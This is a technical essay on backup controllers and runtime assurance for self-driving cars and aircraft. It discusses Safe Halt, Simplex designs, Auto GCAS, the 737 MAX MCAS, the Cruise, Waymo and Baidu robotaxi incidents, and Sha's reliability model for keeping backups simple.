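As future work, Ackermann suggests letting Safe Halt check the planner's normal trajectory with its own sensors. In UNICARagil, Safe Halt could only report the result, because correcting the trajectory would bypass the monitoring system that decides the vehicle's mode. Checking emergency trajectories too would be a natural step, but Safe Halt, a simple component, would then contain a second, more complicated program that engineers also have to verify.

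A checker also takes computing time and needs an accurate model of the machine. Mehmood and colleagues don't think needing a model is too great a burden, because conventional design-time proofs need one too.

### A small library of manoeuvres

Designers can give the backup a few fixed manoeuvres instead of having it accept and check paths from the planner. Engineers then verify each manoeuvre before the machine leaves the factory.

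The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) shows how little such a library may need. When the system detects an imminent crash into the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than 10 s. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed orders to recover, with no effect. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

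In this case, the pilot was the primary controller, and the system did not need information about what he had intended. One manoeuvre was enough because the danger was below and the aircraft could escape by climbing, whereas a road vehicle has no direction that is so reliably clear.

A rough calculation shows how quickly a road library grows. The truck from the first section needs 84 m to stop from 29 m/s at 5 m/s², and it has 0.55 m to spare on either side. If its library contains only arcs of constant radius, the sideways error after a distance s is about

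½ s² |1/R₁ − 1/R₂|

where R₁ is the radius of the bend and R₂ that of the stored arc. On a 600 m bend, an 800 m arc puts the truck 1.5 m off its path by the time it stops, well outside the lane. To cover every steady bend down to a radius of 500 m in both directions, the library needs 13 arcs. At half the braking, the truck travels twice as far, and the number rises to 52.

Real bends tighten and open out, which requires even more entries. Something also has to select the right arc. If the planner does so before the hand-over, it can still pick the wrong one, although it has only 13 options instead of 10²⁵. A map could determine the arc without the planner, as long as the truck's measured position is correct.

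A general command such as "brake and follow the lane" would shorten the list, but some other component would then have to supply the lane as a reference. Similarly, Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of fast fixed-wing aircraft could wait for human help by flying in circles that do not intersect, but something must choose the centre and radius of each aircraft's circle. Counting the entries in a library therefore understates its size when those entries have free parameters.

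### Permission only to slow down

Another remedy is to restrict the vehicle's speed. Safe Halt must already stay within the stored speed limits, but those limits come from the planner, so a stored trajectory can still speed the vehicle up.

A stricter rule would limit the vehicle to its speed at the hand-over and lower that limit every time the vehicle slowed. Once the vehicle stopped, it would stay there until a person released it, so even a bad stored trajectory could not start a new journey. The trajectories in the Safe Halt tests would have broken this rule immediately, so the tests would have had to begin with a moving vehicle.

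If a controller cannot speed the car up again, every slowdown is permanent. For example, a car is travelling at 3 m/s, 40 m from a lay-by, when its radar reports an object that does not exist. The car slows to 1 m/s before the report disappears, so the rest of the trip takes 40 s instead of 13 s. If the false report makes the car stop, the car stays in the traffic lane. Safe Halt avoids this by allowing the car to speed up again, but this also means the car can move off without a new order.

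A ban on accelerating does not guarantee a stop either, because a car could obey it while holding 3 m/s indefinitely. The rule therefore also needs a maximum distance or time, after which the car must brake to a standstill. The rule does not work for a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to maintain its airspeed to stay in the air.

### What the planner has already settled

In any design in which the planner fills the buffer, the backup reads the planner's last accepted message and may keep using it for many seconds. The premise that the backup reads nothing from the disabled planner is therefore false if taken literally. An accurate premise would be that the backup reads nothing the planner writes after the hand-over.

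That message can contain more than a path. Ackermann notes that the planner could specify when to use the direction indicators. The UNICARagil trajectory also includes the vehicle's position at the time of planning. The planner and the tracking layer get their positions from separate systems, which differ by a systematic offset. The tracking layer uses the recorded position to correct for this offset. If that position were wrong, the vehicle could follow a sound path in the wrong place. A checker should examine every field in the message, and designers should remove any field the backup doesn't need.

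In Black-Box Simplex, each accepted sequence begins with the planner's own command. If the order to disable the planner arrives just after that command takes effect, the machine still completes the command. One of the simulated F-16s could fly another 500 m in the 2 s before its next decision. Cutting the command short might be unsafe, because the check covered the rest of the sequence only from the state the machine reaches when the command ends. Shorter cycles reduce the delay but leave less time for checking.

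The planner also determines the machine's state at the hand-over, and no restriction on the buffer can change this. Suppose the backup can only brake in its lane at 4 m/s². The car stops after 12.5 m from 10 m/s and after 50 m from 20 m/s. By choosing a speed between the two, the planner determines where in a 37.5 m stretch of road the car would stop. It also determines which lane the car would block.

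If an automatic monitor triggers the hand-over, the planner also influences the timing, because its rejected command causes the switch to act. If a person orders the hand-over, the planner still influences speed and position, but not the timing.

If the machine stays in the recoverable set throughout the trip, it can stop safely whenever the order comes. The stopping place may not be convenient unless engineers include convenience among the safety limits. For instance, they could forbid the planner to enter a level crossing until the far side has room for the whole vehicle. The vehicle would then wait more often. If the order came while it was on the tracks, a backup permitted only to brake would not be enough, because the vehicle would have to continue to the far side.

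### What the backup sees

A fixed control law gives the right command only if the state it receives is correct. If a learned perception system places the lane 0.5 m to the left of its true position, the backup will steer the truck 0.5 m too far left, leaving 5 cm of the 0.55 m margin. The command still belongs to the set that engineers described in advance, so checking the command alone would not reveal the error.

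Designers have to specify whether disabling the planner also disables the perception software. If they leave perception running, part of the learned system still influences the vehicle's motion. If they switch it off, the backup needs another way to locate itself and detect obstacles.

Safe Halt addresses this with separate obstacle sensing. Each UNICARagil prototype carries two radars, four fisheye cameras and 24 ultrasonic sensors with two control units for this purpose. The radars must detect objects at least 50 m ahead and behind, the distance a vehicle needs to stop from 20 m/s at 4 m/s². The ultrasonic sensors reach up to 4 m. Safe Halt needs only each object's position, size and speed. It does not have to recognise the object as a cyclist or a dustbin, which usually requires a learned classifier.

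Where the sensors overlap, Safe Halt treats an object as real if any one of them reports it. If two independent sensors each miss 1% of objects and each raise a false alarm 1% of the time, together they miss only 0.01%, but their false alarm rate rises to almost 2%. Ackermann accepts this trade because a missed object can cause a collision. A persistent false alarm is also risky because it can keep the vehicle from reaching its stopping place. Without extensive tests in real traffic, Ackermann could not establish whether either error rate was acceptable.

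The separate sensors can't be fully inspected, either. The supplier's control unit combines the camera images with the ultrasonic data before Safe Halt receives the result. That model has no public data sheet, and a confidentiality agreement prevented Ackermann from publishing the supplier's simulations of its coverage. Anyone relying on the no-new-actions argument would need to know what software runs in that unit, especially whether any of it is learned.

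## How do simple controllers cause harm while working as designed?

A backup controller that starts no new actions can still hurt people by doing what its designers specified. Simple or default behaviour caused serious trouble in an airliner and in three fleets of driverless taxis. These cases show how simple rules go wrong, but none is a confirmed failure of a backup controller, so they can't be used to estimate how often backups go wrong.

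| Case | Command | Information behind it | What followed | Was a backup controller involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Push the nose down | One faulty sensor | Two crashes, 346 deaths | No, the function assisted human pilots |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Pull out of traffic after a collision | A front collision registered as a side impact | The car dragged a pedestrian about 6 m | No, the normal driving software was in control |
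| Waymo, December 2025 | Treat dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and sometimes wait for remote confirmation | Traffic lights without power | Cars stood at junctions | No, the planner stayed on |
| Baidu, March 2026 | Stop | Disputed: a lost network link or an engineers' order | More than 100 cars blocked roads in Wuhan | Not publicly known |

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engine housings also produce lift, which makes it too easy to pull the nose up further. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

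The original rule was short:

1. If the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and the measured angle of attack is too high, turn the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5°, at 0.27° a second.
2. Stop if the pilots use their own trim switches, which move the same stabiliser.
3. Five seconds after they release the switches, start again if the reading is still too high.

The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21° too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots pulled it back up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

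The third step allowed small errors to add up. A full activation moves the stabiliser 2.5° in about nine seconds. If the pilot reverses only 2° each time, half a degree remains, and after five rounds the stabiliser is as far out of place as one uncorrected activation would move it. On flight 610, the captain's corrections were long enough to keep the aircraft flying. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter.

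A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, trimmed by hand and reached their destination. Switching off the automation worked because a 737 MAX flies well without MCAS.

Cutting off the electric trim did not save Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Soon after take-off, one sensor's reading jumped to about 75° while the other showed about 15°. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew cut off the electric trim, but by then the stabiliser was well out of place and the aircraft was flying fast. The crew could not turn the stabiliser by hand against the force of the air. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. In the terms used for backup controllers, the aircraft had already left the recoverable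 set for manual trim when the crew disabled the faulty function.

MCAS resembled a runtime-assurance override, which takes effect when a measurement indicates that the machine is close to a limit. It was not a backup, because the pilots were still flying the aircraft. Auto GCAS, the system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot, is also a simple override. Both systems can be right to act against a pilot's commands, but MCAS repeatedly responded to a danger that did not exist.

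Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the company's simulator tests reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. In the real flights, the faulty sensor reading also set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, but the tests did not show whether they would do so with several alarms going off at once.

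A true backup controller with a bad sensor can be just as wrong. The standing robot from the first section has its mass 0.9 m above the ground. If its tilt sensor is off by 10°, a controller that keeps the measured lean at zero will move the mass toward a point 16 cm to one side of the ankles. That is beyond the edge of most feet, so the robot will fall over even though its controller is working as designed.

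### A pull-over with a person under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked but hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 ft (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s). She survived with severe injuries.

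These figures come from a January 2024 report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise had a stake in the result, but the California Department of Motor Vehicles gave nearly the same figures, 20 ft and 7 mph, when it suspended the company's driverless permits.

Exponent found that the software had registered the collision as a side impact. Leaving the traffic lane is sensible after a minor side impact, because a stationary car may cause another crash. The software had also lost track of the woman. One camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not classify or follow them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

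The normal driving software, rather than a simple backup, planned and carried out the pull-over. But many backups would carry out the same command. A pull-over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition, and the speed was close to the 3 m/s used for the creep phase in the Safe Halt examples.

Most of the limits proposed earlier for stored emergency trajectories would not have prevented the pull-over. It was short, ended at rest and was physically possible, and it probably stayed within any corridor a map would have permitted. Only the rule that speed must never rise would have kept the car where it was. Separate sensors might not have helped either, since radar and ultrasonic sensors on a car's body mostly point outwards, and the woman was underneath.

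Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after more kinds of collision. Staying still would have been right in this case, but on a fast road it can be more dangerous than moving.

### A hundred cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police said more than 100 cars were affected and blamed a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Other counts range from about 80 to about 200. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, an elevated road designed for fast traffic, with vehicles passing on both sides.

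The police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis, as Wang (2026) notes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Lu Guanggu, a passenger, told Wang that his car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road and that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He could have opened the door but stayed inside because of the traffic. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes another passenger who stayed in her car on an elevated road until a passing traffic officer helped her leave.

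Most of the danger came after the cars had stopped. Braking from 80 km/h at 4 m/s² takes less than six seconds. If the car then stands in its lane for two hours and 1,000 vehicles an hour use that lane, 2,000 drivers have to notice it in time. A driver at 80 km/h who reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 75 m to stop, but a driver behind a lorry may not see the stopped car until the lorry swerves.

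#### What stopped the cars

Baidu has confirmed neither of the two accounts of the cause. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article, attributes the stop to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. The loss triggered a minimal-risk strategy, which stopped each car where it was. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang soon after the incident that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software.

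In the other account, Baidu's own engineers ordered the cars to stop and collect data. Carscoops attributes this to an unnamed source. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, describes it as a preliminary finding of the official investigation. The article also says the final report was due by the end of May. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that in September Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed.

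Passengers' evidence does not show which account is right. An automated message in Lu's car mentioned a "network issue", but a standard message may not reflect the real cause. Lu also said that the car moved off the main carriageway once the in-car emergency system responded. This suggests that at least his car could still steer and drive but had lacked permission to move, which either account could explain.

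The remedy depends on which account is correct. If the engineers gave an order, authentication would not have helped, because they had genuine access, but two-person approval might have. If the cars lost their connection, the fault lies in the rule for handling that loss, which let a single network failure stop every car that depended on the network. A mandatory Chinese standard, which 凤凰网 says reached its final draft in June 2026, would require cars to handle a lost connection sensibly on their own.

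Zhu told Wang that the cars should ideally have pulled over. The lesson from the Cruise accident was roughly the opposite, because there pulling over caused the harm.

#### Why a hundred stops are worse than one

Stopping may be the right response for one car but create a new hazard when dozens stop together, a view that the technology outlet 36Kr and other Chinese media expressed, according to 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*. Industry analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected that the "safe stop" mechanism had not allowed for large-scale failures.

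The usual safety statistics can hide this risk. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stops in traffic once in 1,000 hours, independently of the others. The fleet averages one stop an hour. In a second fleet of the same size, the cars never stop individually, but a network fault stops 100 of them together once every 100 hours. This fleet also averages one stop an hour, so both have the same rate per hour of driving.

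The difference is how long people wait for help. Suppose that ten recovery crews each need 20 minutes per car, including travel. In the first fleet, a crew is nearly always free, so the passenger gets help within about 20 minutes. In the second, the crews clear ten cars every 20 minutes, so the last passenger waits 200 minutes and the average wait is 110. In Wuhan, a screen in one car displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, which may be realistic when one car breaks down, but nobody came.

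Determinism makes the problem worse because if 100 cars have the same controller and lose the same signal, they all stop. A learned planner shares this weakness if every car runs the same version, but a simple backup has fewer ways to adapt to the street each car is on.

An operator could disable a fleet's planners in groups. With the ten crews above, stopping ten cars every 20 minutes would keep each wait to about 20 minutes, but the last ten cars would stay under their planners for three hours after the first order. That may be acceptable if the operator has found a minor defect, but not if the planners have started steering cars into people. Stopping cars on quiet streets first would reduce the obstruction, but cars on the ring road, where a planner's mistake could do the most damage, would then keep their planners longest.

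China suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles, so no company could add robotaxis to its fleet or expand to another city, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The suspension affected companies whose cars had worked normally. Authorisations were in force again by late July, San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly on suburban roads.

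### Waiting at dark junctions in San Francisco

Self-driving cars can also block city streets while their planners are running normally. In December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. In *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, Jacobs describes clusters of Waymo cars stopped at intersections. Waymo, which had more than 800 vehicles in the Bay Area, temporarily suspended its service.

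Waymo's cars followed the standard rule for human drivers and treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power outage, but that some first asked remote staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived together that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The outage also disrupted public transport and other traffic, so the robotaxis caused only part of the gridlock.

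Nobody had disabled the planners. The case matters because the cars again stood still by default and depended on a limited number of people to release them. A backup controller that keeps a system stopped until a person gives permission creates the same dependence.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose each of 800 cars sends a help request once every four hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Staff then receive 200 requests an hour, or 100 minutes of work, which five people can handle easily.

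Now suppose that 300 cars are in the area without power and that each drives for ten minutes between requests. The same five people can release ten cars a minute, so only about 100 cars can be moving at any time. The other 200 wait about 20 minutes each.

| Remote staff | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 15 | Nearly all 300 | Few | Under a minute or so |

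The company would need three times its usual staff within minutes of the power failure. It could instead let the cars cross dark junctions without asking, which would remove the queue but also the check that asking was meant to provide.

### Is simplicity to blame?

Engineers who favour simple backups can reply that these were faults of specification and sensing. MCAS received a bad sensor reading and had too much authority over the stabiliser. The Cruise car misidentified a collision, and its driving software was complex. In Wuhan, someone had apparently decided that stopping in a fast lane was acceptable. A more complicated controller with the same inputs and instructions might have failed in the same way.

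The reply is largely right about MCAS. Boeing corrected it without replacing its simple rule with a more intelligent one, and the US Federal Aviation Administration approved the new version in 2020. It compares the readings from both sensors and does nothing if they differ by 5.5° or more. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can no longer move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot counter it with the control column.

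MCAS can switch itself off when its sensors disagree because the pilots are still flying, but a backup controller cannot always do the same. Once the planner is off, nothing else can take over, so the backup must keep steering or balancing. If it has two sensors and they disagree, it can tell that one is wrong but not which. It needs a third sensor, a model of how the machine should be moving, or a last resort such as the preset brake pressure.

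The Cruise accident illustrates a problem that better rules cannot fix. A deterministic controller can receive the same information in two situations, one where the car must stay still and one where it must move. Because the controller responds the same way in both, it will be wrong in one of them.

Designers can still choose the less harmful default. Suppose that 1% of the collisions that register as minor side impacts actually leave a person under the car. Staying put is then the better rule if dragging someone is, on average, more than 99 times as harmful as leaving a car in traffic after a minor collision. It very probably is on a slow city street. This is less clear on a Wuhan ring road at night, where a rear-end collision at 80 km/h can also kill. The controller could use a different rule for each type of road, but it would need to identify the type of road it was on. Wherever the rule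 was to move, it would still drag the person in the 1% of cases where someone was under the car. Avoiding that requires information about what is under the car, and each additional sensor or classifier makes the backup less simple.

Fleet-wide stops are even harder to blame on a single car's specification. Each robotaxi in Wuhan may have met its own requirements while the fleet blocked the roads. Engineers could write a fleet-level rule, for instance that no more than ten cars may stop on the same ring road at once. To follow it, each car would need a working network connection to know what the others were doing, and in one of the two accounts of Wuhan, that connection failed.

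## How capable should the backup be?

A backup controller that perceives and decides more can reach better stopping places. It could tell a ring road from a side street, or check that the hard shoulder is free before moving onto it. But each new ability adds code and sensors, and often a learned component. These additions make the backup harder to verify and more like the planner it is meant to replace. If the two become similar enough, the same unusual situation may cause both to fail.

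### Sha's reliability model

Sha put the case for simplicity into a formula. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on his slides, starts from three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and every budget is finite. A function that fits the first two is

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where R is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on making it reliable, and k is a constant. The failure rate is therefore kC/E. A program that is twice as complex fails twice as often for the same effort. Halving the failure rate takes twice the effort, so each further halving costs as much as all the work done before it.

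Suppose a team splits a fixed budget of effort equally among three full versions of a controller and lets them vote. Each version then fails three times as often as a single version given the whole budget would. The lecture concludes that this kind of diversity does not win, but by the formula, the single version beats the vote only if it has more than about a 4.4% chance of failing during the mission. Below that, the vote is more reliable on paper, provided that the three versions fail independently, and programs written to the same specification may not.

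Sha's alternative is a second program that meets only the safety requirements. The lecture's example is power steering. A driver must be able to steer even when the power fails, and a mechanical linkage is enough for that. Making the wheel easy to turn is a performance requirement, so the linkage doesn't have to do it.

To apply the model to a planner and a backup, suppose that spending the whole budget on the planner would give one failure in 1,000 hours. Now suppose the team moves part of that budget to a backup that fails independently of the planner.

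| Backup's share of the effort | Planner failures per 1,000 hours | Both fail in the same hour, if the backup is 1% as complex as the planner | Both fail in the same hour, if the backup is 50% as complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | Once in 9 million hours | Once in 180,000 hours |
| 50% | 2 | Once in 25 million hours | Once in 500,000 hours |
| 90% | 10 | Once in 9 million hours | Once in 180,000 hours |

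Splitting the budget evenly between the planner and the backup gives the fewest double failures, however complex the backup is, because the double-failure rate is proportional to 1/(f(1 − f)), where f is the backup's share. But the planner then fails twice as often as it would with the whole budget, and each failure causes a hand-over. With a simple backup, a 10% share looks better, since the planner fails only 11% more often.

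Dividing the effort differently cannot make up for a complicated backup. Raising the backup's complexity from 1% to 50% of the planner's makes double failures 50 times as frequent in every row, while switching from the worst split shown to the best one reduces them by less than a factor of three.

If an operator deliberately disables the planner, only the backup's failure rate matters. Raising the backup's share from 10% to 50% cuts that rate to a fifth, so a team that expects operators to do this has a reason to give the backup a larger share than the double-failure figures suggest.

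### What the formula leaves out

The model is a mathematical argument more than a tool for prediction. It gives no way to measure k, and complexity has no agreed unit. A neural network, for example, may take few lines of code but contain millions of learned parameters. The constant failure rate is also doubtful for software, which fails when a particular input triggers a particular bug. A backup might run for years without failing and then fail on every icy bend. The calculation above also leaves out the switch, which needs some of the effort, and any shared causes of failure, which could easily outweigh the independent ones.

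A more basic problem is that the model counts only departures from the specification as failures. If a backup stops a car in a fast lane because it was designed to, that counts as a success.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a simple backup never malfunctions, but one in 200 of its stops in a fast lane leads to a crash. A capable backup malfunctions and crashes in one hand-over in 500. In the rest it pulls over, and one in 2,000 of those stops leads to a crash. The capable backup therefore has about one crash in 400 hand-overs, half the simple backup's rate. On a quiet street, where a stop in the lane might lead to a crash only once in 5,000 times, the simple backup is at least ten times safer, because the capable one still malfunctions and crashes once in 500 hand-overs.

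How capable the backup should be therefore depends on where the machine operates. A delivery robot on a pavement gains little from a highly capable backup, but a motorway truck may gain a great deal.

### Sensor range and speed

Because the order to disable the planner can come at any moment, the car must always be able to stop within the range of the backup's own sensors. For a sensor range d, a delay τ and braking b, the highest permitted speed is

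v = b(√(τ² + 2d/b) − τ)

With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², this gives:

| Backup's sensor range | Highest speed | In km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 13.6 m/s | 49 |
| 50 m | 18.1 m/s | 65 |
| 60 m | 20.0 m/s | 72 |
| 120 m | 29.0 m/s | 105 |

A 10 km trip takes 8 minutes 20 seconds at 20 m/s and more than 12 minutes at 13.6 m/s. Even if the planner has cameras that see 200 m ahead, they do not raise the limit, because the backup cannot rely on them after the hand-over. The table also applies only to stationary obstacles, since an oncoming car would use up part of the distance.

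A sensor's range depends on what it has to detect. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses a lidar method that is proven to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose the required height is 10 cm plus 1 cm for every metre of distance. The guarantee then covers a 70 cm object up to 60 m away, but a 40 cm object only up to 30 m. If designers want the backup to stop for the smaller object, the car is limited to 13.6 m/s. Relying on simple, provable sensing therefore limits the car's speed, and a learned detector that usually spots small objects much farther away cannot raise that limit without a guarantee of its own.

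### The cost of needless hand-overs

Real emergencies are rare, so most alarms will be false, even with a good switch. Suppose that a vehicle needs its backup once in 100,000 hours and that the switch raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. Then 100 of every 101 hand-overs, or 99%, are unnecessary. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours a year would have 30 necessary hand-overs and 3,000 unnecessary ones each year.

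If there are 100 needless hand-overs for each real need, and each real need would otherwise have ended in one serious crash, even a backup that prevents all of those crashes does more harm than good once more than one in 100 needless hand-overs causes a comparable crash. That is a realistic risk for a backup that stops in a fast lane.

A more capable backup makes false alarms less harmful, because a needless trip to a lay-by is safer than a needless stop in traffic. It can also reduce the number of false alarms, because a larger recoverable set lets the switch act later.

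Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision system, limits false alarms by waiting. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, it begins its recovery "at the last instant". By then, a pilot flying low on purpose will normally have pulled up. An aircraft diving at 45° and 200 m/s loses 141 m of height every second, so a system that acted one second sooner would take over 141 m higher, where a low pass might still be routine. But a late recovery leaves little room for error in the aircraft's position or the map.

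### From one manoeuvre to a full landing

Auto GCAS has the best operational record of any simple backup described here. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, up from the laboratory's count of ten aircraft and 11 pilots after a rescue in July 2020. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flights into the ground cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory, which helped develop the system, claims it can prevent 98% of them. The US Navy also plans to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

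Auto GCAS's single roll-and-pull manoeuvre is simple, but deciding when to perform it is not. The system needs GPS and a digital terrain map, and it scans the ground around the aircraft's projected path. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research behind it. Air Combat Command reports that the test programme that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real ones, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560 (at 95% confidence). In Sha's terms, Auto GCAS took a very large effort for a small amount of complexity.

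The next step up, Auto ICAS, has been harder. It adds protection against mid-air collisions, and the laboratory demonstrated it in flight tests in 2017. Auto GCAS can save an aircraft using only onboard equipment and GPS, but Auto ICAS also needs a fast, encrypted data link to receive the positions that other aircraft transmit. When the laboratory described the project a few years after those tests, no suitable link was available for service.

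Garmin's Autoland, for light aircraft, is a much more capable backup. Once activated, it takes full control, chooses an airport, radios air traffic control and lands. Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that more than 2,500 aircraft now carry it, but that it has had only one recorded activation in a real emergency. That was in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Autoland landed it safely near Denver with two pilots and no passengers on board.

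This may also have been a needless hand-over. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* quotes the aircraft's owner as saying that the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. Yet the system automatically radioed that the crew was incapacitated, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg. Even if the hand-over was unnecessary, it did little harm, because the aircraft landed on a runway.

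One success is almost no evidence of how often Autoland would fail. But its certification shows that regulators will accept a backup that chooses its own destination, at least where the choice is narrow. Airports are in fixed places with runways of known length, and controllers can clear other aircraft out of the way. A car looking for somewhere to stop in a city has no comparable set of known stopping places and no controller to clear traffic for it.

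### What the backup borrows from the planner

Road-vehicle designers have tried to make backups more capable by reusing some of the main planner's work instead of building a second planner. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), an early example, added a rule-based layer to a planner trained on 300 hours of human driving. The layer checked each planned trajectory against the vehicle's physical limits, traffic rules such as red lights and right of way, and the predicted movements of other road users. If a trajectory failed, the layer generated several lane-following alternatives, which kept the car's speed, kept its distance from the vehicle ahead or made an emergency stop. It then chose the alternative that passed the same checks and was closest to the planner's original trajectory.

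In simulation, the layer had the following effects:

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With the rule-based layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions (including passes within 5 cm) | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human had | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer prevented 95% of the collisions but made the car drive more timidly. Some of the remaining collisions happened because the layer did not limit how close the car could come to the edge of its lane, or fully account for uncertainty about what other drivers would do. Vitelli and colleagues also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board. At the simulated rate, a car with the layer would have had about 0.7 collisions over that distance, so the road test was too short to confirm the improvement.

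During the road test, the layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. A fallback used that often is effectively part of the normal driving system. It also could not work in its existing form after a deliberate shutdown, because it picks the trajectory closest to the planner's, and there would be no planner trajectory to match. It would need its own rule for choosing where to go, which would give it some of the decision authority that the operator had just taken away.

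*Synergistic Simplex* borrows less from the learned system. In its predecessor, Perception Simplex, a safety layer brought the car to a full stop when it detected an obstacle that the learned system had missed. The layer had no lane information, so it also stopped the car for objects beside its path. Synergistic Simplex gives the layer the learned system's lane estimate, so it can brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, ease off the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignore anything farther away.

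Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from depending on unverified output like this. The argument for allowing it here is that lane detection and obstacle detection don't feed into each other. If only obstacle detection fails, the lane estimate is still right and the guarantee holds. The guarantee doesn't cover a wrong lane estimate, but that would endanger the car anyway, since it needs the estimate to stay in its lane.

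The borrowing does increase the risk if both functions fail together. If each fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each link in the system, the chance of an unsafe command is 75% with no safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex. Such a double fault is more plausible than the word "independent" suggests, because the definition of independence does not rule out a common cause, and in the experiments a single network produced both outputs from the same sensor data.

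In a small simulator test, the learned system missed an obstacle in the lane next to the car's. Perception Simplex completed one run out of ten and Synergistic Simplex seven, both without a collision. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both designs stopped in time in every run, while the learned system alone always crashed. All the obstacles were stationary, and the sensors and lane estimates were assumed to be correct.

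Disabling the planner would undo much of this gain, because the same network estimated the lanes and did the driving. Unless designers left a learned lane detector running, the backup would again have to stop for everything nearby.

### A better alarm or a better fallback?

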